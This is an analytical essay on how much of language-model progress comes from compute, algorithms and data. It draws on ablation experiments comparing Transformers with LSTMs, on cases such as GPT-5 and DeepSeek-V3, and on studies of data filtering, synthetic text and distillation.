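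Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Before the reasoning techniques of late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that used these techniques and cost $20 million to pre-train could match an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

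This is the best recent evidence that a developer can improve on its own best model without a larger training run. It is part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs kept growing 5× a year.

The comparison is weaker evidence about compute in general. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from test-time compute. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, in which case GPT-5's smaller training run relied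 partly on the compute used to train that larger model.

Ord's point that reinforcement learning started from a tiny base applies here too. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total by only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that raises it more than fivefold. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and concluded that such growth could not last much longer than a year. It therefore expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. On this account, OpenAI used a better method instead of a larger run, but would soon need larger runs again.

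### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a training run of 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this as proof that a developer no longer needs much compute.

The fairest comparison for DeepSeek-V3 is with Llama 3.1 405B, because we know how much compute both models used. Llama came out five months earlier and scored lower, although it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much as V3. Comparisons with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less useful because Epoch AI inferred their compute from benchmark scores, so an efficient model would appear to have used more compute than it did. When Epoch AI tested this method on DeepSeek-V2, it overestimated the compute by a factor of 4.6.

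Much of V3's advantage came from activating so few of its parameters, an idea that *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces to Google's GShard in 2020 and to Mixtral, an open model from January 2024. DeepSeek refined it, for example by finding a better way to spread tokens evenly across the model's experts. Most earlier designs added a penalty to the loss when some experts got too many tokens, which balances the load but makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead lowers an overloaded expert's score a little after each training step, so that the router chooses it less often.

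Other improvements reduced the cost of training V3 without reducing its FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and had its chips exchange data while they computed. Both changes let the chips do more operations per second, which reduced the GPU-hours needed, but training still took 6ND operations. Using the $5.6 million figure to measure algorithmic progress therefore also counts some of this engineering.

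The price also leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", as the report states. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models. V3 roughly matched the leading closed models but did not surpass them, so it is better evidence about the cost of reaching a known level of performance than about what it takes to set a new one.

R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, is a weaker case. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that R1 matched o1's reasoning at "significantly lower training costs". But OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training cost, and Epoch AI gives no estimate of its compute, so outsiders cannot check how large the saving was. DeepSeek also benefited from going second, since o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning.

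### How far open-weight and Chinese models lag

If compute puts a developer at the frontier, developers with less of it should fall behind by a predictable amount. A follower with the same methods as the leader but a fixed fraction of its compute lags by the time it takes the leader's effective compute to grow by the ratio of their compute. The lags below assume that training compute grows 5× a year.

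| Compute deficit | Lag if methods improve 3× a year | Lag if methods improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 20 months | 14 months |

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them, have done better than this. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it takes less than a year for frontier capabilities to reach open models small enough to run on a personal computer. Models that small are usually trained with far less compute than the leading models. For example, training gpt-oss-20b took about a seventieth of the compute that GPT-4 had taken two years earlier. Under the table's assumptions, a gap that large should mean a lag of more than a year.

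Something other than shared methods must therefore help small models catch up, and distillation is an obvious candidate. Developers may also have tuned small models to the benchmarks used for the comparison, which would make the gap look narrower than it is in ordinary use. The lag could also be longer than public releases suggest, because leading companies may keep their best models private for months.

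Chinese developers have a large compute deficit, though a smaller one than a model for personal computers. In Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest run by a Chinese developer was GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirteenth of the compute used for Grok 3. With equally good methods, a thirteenfold deficit would mean a lag of 8 to 11 months. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with even less compute than GLM-4-Plus and came out seven months after GPT-4o. A lag of well under a year would therefore suggest that Chinese developers are at least as efficient as American ones, though compute could still be the reason they are behind. Export controls limit the chips they can buy, which gives them a stronger incentive to use compute efficiently, and they too can distil from stronger models.

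In 2026 Chinese developers have also built larger models, in addition to improving efficiency. The *Models Table* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice the size of V3, and several other Chinese models at a trillion or more. Total parameters are a poor guide to training compute, as DeepSeek-V3 shows, but these companies evidently still expect larger models to be better.

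### The "slow death" of scaling

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs, makes a broader case against relying on size in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in an earlier essay on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her evidence that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. She also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that such cases form a systematic trend.

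Recent small models still take a lot of compute to train, however, because they train on enormous amounts of text. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI's figures, nearly as much as Llama 2 70B, although it has about a ninth of the parameters. Some of the progress that seems to have come without scale therefore came from using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text, which makes the finished model cheaper to run.

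Hooker's examples also compare new models with old ones. They show that the compute needed for a known level of performance has fallen, which Mertens and colleagues also found, using the same leaderboard as their main source. Falcon and BLOOM were not the best models when the smaller ones overtook them, so these cases do not show what is needed to set a new record. GPT-5 is a better example for her argument because it outperformed a larger training run by the same company only six months later, although it may have needed more research compute.

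To find out whether size has stopped helping, we need to compare large and small models made with the same methods. Llama 3 8B may beat Falcon 180B, but Meta also trained a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Across the eight models tmychow examined, scores still rose with compute.

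## Ablation experiments that take innovations away one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component of a working system with its predecessor and train the altered system from scratch. The component's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the altered system's training compute must increase to match the original's loss. The researchers train every model themselves, so they don't have to guess how much compute a company used.

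Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from historical records. Their networks were tiny by modern standards, at 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. They compared Transformers with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network.

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size set of numbers as a running memory. At each token it erases part of that memory, writes something new and predicts the next token from the result. A name that appeared 500 tokens ago can help with the prediction only if it has survived 500 of these updates. A Transformer keeps information about every earlier token. At each position, an operation called attention calculates how relevant each earlier token is and takes an average of their information,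 weighted by relevance. The Transformer can therefore use a name from 500 tokens back in a single step. During training it also processes all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to go through them in order.

### What single changes are worth

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components one by one.

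| Modern choice and its predecessor | What it affects | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | The algorithm that adjusts the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the network represents the order of tokens | 1.44 |
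| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The formula each unit applies to its input | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | A simpler form of the same rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer instead of older learning-rate schedules | How the size of each weight change varies during training | under 1.05 |

None of these reaches 2. The experiments compared the models at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. A model with that loss is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so the test is weak evidence about models that write well. Counting FLOP also leaves out other benefits. RMSNorm and better schedules make training more stable, and a developer whose large run would otherwise collapse may value that more than a 9 per cent saving.

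If improvements were independent, their gains would multiply, so a 2× method and a 3× method would give 6× together. To test this, the researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected efficiency gain of 3.55× for the modern version over the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. When they also included the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the expected gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

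They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car wasn't designed for it. Someone who swapped parts one at a time would therefore blame each old part for some of the mismatch and overestimate how much each new part improved on it.

Part of this shortfall may come from how they measured the gains. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from models of one size. When they used individual training curves for the combined changes too, the four later components together gave a 2.7× gain, much closer to 3.55×. The gains probably overlap, but it isn't clear by how much.

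### Two lines with different slopes

Next, they trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Increasing compute tenfold therefore cut the loss above that floor by 19 per cent for the Transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM.

On a graph of reducible loss against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, each design follows a straight line sloping downward, and the Transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's. The horizontal gap between the lines shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, and this gap widens as the loss gets lower.

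The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, and about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017. We can calculate from the two exponents that each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to keep up (10 to the power of 0.093/0.067). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 each time, without anyone improving the Transformer.

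The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its line runs nearly parallel to the modern Transformer's. Changing the optimiser hardly altered the slope either. Of the changes tested, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer was clearly scale-dependent.

They also calculated how the benefit of a second change, dividing compute differently between model size and text, depends on scale. If the Chinchilla formula is correct, a developer who follows the division that Kaplan and colleagues recommended loses almost no efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but uses about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary at 10²¹ FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³. Correcting the division therefore helped little until training runs became very large.

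### Rebuilding a decade of progress

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. They included a published estimate of a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to test at small scale, and reduced the gains from the other components to allow for overlap.

| Step | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
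|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times the total, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

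For small runs the measured gain is much smaller, at 7.9×. Multiplying it by published estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenisers (1.6×) brings it to only about 76×. At 10¹⁶ FLOP they think progress may have been as low as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's Law would give over ten years.

This could explain why the historical record looks like a steady stream of inventions. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew steadily with it. A statistician who includes the date in a formula but gives every architecture the same slope may attribute that growth to new methods arriving each year.

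A commenter under Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questioned whether Ho and colleagues' method would make this mistake. Their data include models of different sizes from the same period, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute, the formula should show no progress. The commenter added that date and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho has since endorsed the main point about scale-dependence.

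The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers differs only in size, with each year's model trained on more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at 2×, with no growth. The total gain of 3,360× depends on the reference too. Against a 2017-style Transformer with Kaplan's proportions, the LSTM step no longer counts, and the remaining gains multiply to about 10×, or roughly 1.5× a year from 2017 to 2023.

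The Transformer was worth about 6× in the small experiments, and most of its estimated 352× appears only when the new design is combined with extra compute. Without the Transformer, developers would have stayed on the LSTM's shallower scaling line as compute grew. One of the paper's headings suggests that compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress, but the results support the dependence claim better than the accounting claim, because they suggest that a freeze on compute would have removed much of what researchers later counted as algorithmic progress.

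### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude above the range tested. If a Transformer is more than a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM at that budget, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, some eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiments.

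Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the total over such distances. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the historical estimate of 22,000×, but also totals far below it, so the reconstruction doesn't confirm the estimate. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave 6,930×, about twice the latest figure.

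The share that comes from scale-dependent changes is more stable. It stayed above half in all the sensitivity tests, and the researchers' laboratory, MIT FutureTech, reported 91 per cent in a summary of an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to 2025. However, the share is large partly because of the choice of reference. In any comparison that starts with an LSTM and ends with a Transformer, the switch between them will matter most.

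*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough check with larger models, using the original Transformer paper's comparison of systems for translating English into French. The best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 23 times as much as the basic Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a combination of several older models that had taken 52 times as much compute. This is a different task, and some of the older systems weren't LSTMs. But these gains of roughly 20× to 50× are at least close to the extrapolated 77×, which suggests that the extrapolation was not badly wrong at 2017 compute budgets. The comparison can't test the extrapolation at the much larger budgets of 2023.

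The LSTM baseline is a more serious weakness. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes, but took most other settings from earlier work. Lourie, Cho and colleagues needed 256 combinations of settings to get an accurate scaling law from models of about this size. The Transformer's exponent matches the result of Porian and colleagues, who tuned more extensively, but few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. If better settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the true LSTM line is steeper and the Transformer's advantage grows more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues mention a similar case, in which researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until another team found settings that nearly closed the gap.

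The training passages were also only 128 tokens long. A Transformer's direct access to earlier tokens should matter more in longer texts, so its advantage might be larger in practice. Because errors are possible in both directions, the experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how fast it grows.

The 3.7× gain from Chinchilla's proportions assumes that developers had previously followed Kaplan's advice, but whether they did is unknown for many models. It also uses the original Chinchilla constants, and the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated give about 2.4× instead. This lower figure would leave the total unchanged and attribute more of it to the Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues obtained the 352× by removing the Chinchilla gain from a larger measured advantage.

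The reconstruction may also understate scale-dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute. The estimated advantage was 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, while the reconstruction uses a constant 2×. The small difference in slope between the Retro and modern Transformers also suggests an understatement. If that difference persisted up to the 2023 budget, it would roughly double the gain from the later components.

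The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought considers it likely that the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on scale too. A model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to level off at lower scores. But nobody has measured a compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning across scales, which would be hard because the result also depends on all the earlier stages of training.

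### Did researchers look for methods that suit large runs?

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case of scale-dependence. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. In their alternative, it equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 leaves capability at 100, but raising both to 100 increases it to 10,000. Under this model, research without additional compute would eventually stop improving AI.

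Cunningham and colleagues then question whether the historical pattern would persist if compute stopped growing. Developers expected their budgets to grow, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. The paper suggests that nobody has found a way to build a superintelligent system that requires more compute than we have, because people have little reason to look for such a method early and no way to test it. By the same logic, researchers with a fixed budget would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this effect of incentives on the direction of research directed technical change.

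The ablations can't rule this out, because Gundlach and colleagues tested components that had become standard in large models, and a method that helped only small runs would probably never have become standard. But many researchers have had small budgets throughout this period and good reason to use them well. If large gains were easy to find at small scale, some of these researchers should have found them. This is weak evidence, though, because many of them were trying to contribute to larger models, and far more people would work on small runs if large ones were impossible.

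The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, comes closer to the situation that Cunningham and colleagues imagine. Entrants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible. A commenter on Byrnes's post analysed the results and found that the records kept falling, but by less each time after about the twelfth. The contest measures time instead of FLOP, so some of the gains come from using the chips better. Still, it shows that people can keep finding improvements for a small, fixed target, though with diminishing returns.

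### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues also distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally in small and large runs, from compute-dependent ones, which bring large benefits in large runs but help little or even do harm in small ones. They classify rotary position encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent and the Transformer as compute-dependent, which agrees with the findings at MIT.

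Their explanation for the Transformer is that attention has a high overhead. Attention compares each token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. In return, the model can process the whole text in parallel, which an LSTM cannot do, but this mainly saves time and doesn't by itself explain why the Transformer needs fewer FLOP.

One experiment tested the distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent advances by training small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent advances together gave gains of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent advances made the smaller models worse and left the larger models roughly level with the baseline. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach the scale at which compute-dependent advances are supposed to help.

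The two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7×, based on a published training speed-up, and call the models compute-dependent, partly because they need large amounts of memory and fast connections between chips. Those requirements make the models impractical for a developer with little hardware, but they don't establish that the gain per FLOP grows with compute. The team also classifies sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, as compute-dependent because it matters most for very long texts. Their category is therefore broader than scale-dependence, where the gain rises with training compute.

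They also put more weight on the advances that work at any scale, and conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it. A combined gain of 3.5× supports this, but it is small compared with their estimate of 20× to 50× for the Transformer alone. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson summarises his team's results by saying that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The results support the claim about validation well, since a small test could make a compute-dependent method look useless. The claim about finding them is less certain, because his team also writes that researchers may often identify such innovations in smaller experiments first.

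### What else counts as algorithmic progress

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, tried to list everything people mean by algorithmic progress. He relied heavily on the MIT experiments for the first of his five categories and on rough guesses for the others.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, optimisers, normalisation | Probably under 10× since 2018, beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
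| Longer texts | Forms of attention that use less memory | Important, but no number |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster attention programs | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but no general number |
| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | No number |

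His limit of 10× for the core algorithm amounts to about 30 per cent a year, much less than Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly discover improvements, many worth about 1.2×, some 2× and a few 10×. Kept up for seven years, 4× a year would multiply to about 16,000×, which Byrnes finds implausible. (Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be faster than in the past.)

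Byrnes suspects that some of the gains in such estimates are counted twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 per cent busy. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40 per cent. Engineers who bring it back to 60 have made a real 1.5× improvement, but an outsider's measure of compute growth already includes it, because the company's total computation rose in line with its number of chips. A commenter collected figures that support the idea that this engineering work mostly keeps pace with larger clusters. Large training runs achieved about 30 per cent of their chips' peak speed in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022 and around 40 per cent in 2024 and 2025.

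The same commenter thought Byrnes had set the limit for core algorithms too low. The MIT team tested about six innovations, while DeepSeek and other developers have published dozens more, including a newer optimiser, Muon, that may give a 2× gain on its own. One of the MIT researchers replied that many of these came after mid-2023, outside the period the team set out to explain. Byrnes had earlier guessed 3× to 5× and raised his limit to 10× after such comments. The MIT ablations suggest that separate gains overlap, so we can't simply multiply the claimed benefits of dozens of new techniques to get a total.

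As a check, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, a recent open project by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, optimisation 2.5× and better data 8×. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. The largest factor is better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses a carefully filtered collection of educational text. Nanochat is cheap enough that researchers could test this factor by retraining it on the older kind of text.

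## Evidence that better data explains much of the gain

Byrnes guessed that data was the largest factor. In August 2025 Beren Millidge went further, arguing that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress has come from better training data, and that they should count data as a third input beside compute and algorithms. He thought recent years had brought few new methods with a large effect, mainly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

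Millidge's best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to parents preparing a child for one exam from birth.

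Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence and that the argument is "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 example is also imperfect because the dataset was bigger as well as better, and extra tokens count as compute under the 6ND rule. He proposed a cleaner test, in which old and new designs are each trained on old and new data with the same compute.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

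*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment close to this. Patel's team took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different pairings of recipe and text with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

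This is the best support so far for Millidge's view, but the size of data's share is uncertain. Multiplying the separate gains from recipe and text gives a 44-fold improvement, but when the team changed both together, efficiency rose only 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains overlap, as the components did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, so data's share depends on which change we count first.

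The experiment's design also favours data as the explanation. Its 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and the team used the best split between model size and amount of training text for every combination. The experiment therefore leaves out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction to that split, which together produced 88 per cent of the gain in the MIT reconstruction.

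The runs were also tiny, and even the largest used only about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute. Patel's team suspects that text quality matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. They also think that many model innovations help mainly by keeping very large runs stable and affordable, which a small experiment can't measure.

In this experiment, "better" text means text that prepares a model for the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

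### Filtering the web

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) compared text collections in larger models while keeping the model design and training settings fixed. The researchers started with 240 trillion tokens of raw web pages, extracted the readable parts, removed duplicates and kept the tenth of the documents that a simple classifier rated highest. The classifier judged documents by their words and pairs of words. It had learned to favour text resembling answers to instructions or popular explanations on Reddit, and it worked better than asking a language model whether each page was useful.

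A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.3 per cent on MMLU after training on 140 billion tokens of the DCLM dataset. An identical model scored 37.3 per cent after 280 billion tokens of a rival dataset, FineWeb-Edu. For models of the same size, half the tokens means half the compute, and the DCLM model still scored slightly higher, so the gain in compute efficiency was just over twofold. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain DCLM's results, because removing text that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score. Li and colleagues also report a sevenfold reduction in compute relative to Llama 2 7B, but that comparison is not controlled because Meta used a different training set-up.

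FineWeb-Edu was itself a large improvement on earlier collections. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) made it by selecting educational pages from a collection of 15 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after training on 38 billion of the selected tokens. An identical model needed about 300 billion tokens from Matrix, another open collection, to do as well, which is about eight times as many, though both scores are close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. However, models trained on the full collection were better at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages.

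Later filters have brought smaller gains. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) matched DCLM's overall score with 39 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, a gain of about 1.5 times.

The usefulness of a dataset also depends on how a model uses it. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) quotes MMLU scores of 53.4 for a model trained on a trillion tokens of DCLM and 42.9 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But when a trained model could search either dataset while answering, FineWeb-Edu was just as good. FineWeb-Edu apparently contained the knowledge needed, but training on DCLM better prepared a model to answer without looking anything up.

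Researchers disagree about whether small experiments can identify the best text for large runs. Li and colleagues found that dataset rankings in small models closely matched those at 7 billion parameters. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and found that the rankings changed with scale (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2026). Li and colleagues compared benchmark scores across scales at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, while Ardalani and colleagues measured loss and varied model size and the amount of text separately. Ardalani and colleagues also found that text quality changes the exponents of the scaling law, so better data can be a scale-dependent innovation too.

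### Rewriting the web

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a language model, such as web pages rewritten as clear prose or as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that, at larger data budgets, training on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. Larger models seemed to benefit less from synthetic data.

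*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a gain of 7.7 over RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and 2.7 over Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic one. The larger figure includes the effect of filtering, because DatologyAI rewrote pages from a high-quality part of DCLM.

In *It's All Training* (2026), a small model trained entirely on synthetic text beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. We can't convert this lead into a compute-equivalent gain, because the other two models never rose above chance on MMLU.

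For comparison, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a change of architecture on the same training text. With Canon layers, which let each position mix in information from its neighbours, an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30 per cent fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score.

| Change | Parameters | Measure | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM instead of FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | MMLU | just over 2 |
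| FineWeb-Edu instead of Matrix | 1.7 billion | MMLU | about 8 |
| FLUX instead of DCLM | 3 billion | Aggregate score | 1.5 |
| One-third rewritten pages instead of web text alone | up to 3 billion | Loss | 5–10 |
| BeyondWeb instead of RedPajama | 8 billion | 14 benchmarks | 7.7 |
| BeyondWeb instead of Nemotron-Synth | 8 billion | 14 benchmarks | 2.7 |
| Canon layers, with the same text | 8 billion | MMLU | 1.4 |

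Several of these gains exceed the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature as the gain from better datasets. But Alex Fogelson, a co-author, has written that they don't claim data must explain the gap their experiments left. The largest gains are measured against lightly filtered text. New datasets gained between 1.5× and 2.7× over the best collections already available. All the figures for synthetic text exclude the compute used to generate it.

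### The teacher's compute

Estimates for distilled models also usually leave out the teacher's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, an apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times.

In a fuller example with invented numbers, a developer trains a teacher model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A student model with 10 billion parameters trains on this text, which takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Without the teacher, reaching the student's score would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

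| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10²³ | 30 |
| Also writing the text | 5.2 × 10²³ | 6.9 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.55 |

The usual accounting gives a gain of 30. If the developer trained the teacher only to produce this student, the true gain is 0.55, which means ordinary training would have used less compute. If the same teacher produces ten such students, the gain for each is 3.2.

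A follower that can use another developer's teacher model pays only the costs in the first row or two of the table, so distillation makes catching up cheap. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the improvement in running costs to distillation. A frontier developer also has to pay for the teacher, so distillation saves it much less. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees a possible exception in OpenAI, which he thinks may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

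Rewriting web pages seems to depend less on what the teacher knows. In DatologyAI's tests, models with more than 3 billion parameters were barely better at rewriting than smaller ones, and plain summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a larger model. A small model could therefore help train a much larger one. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from rewritten text.

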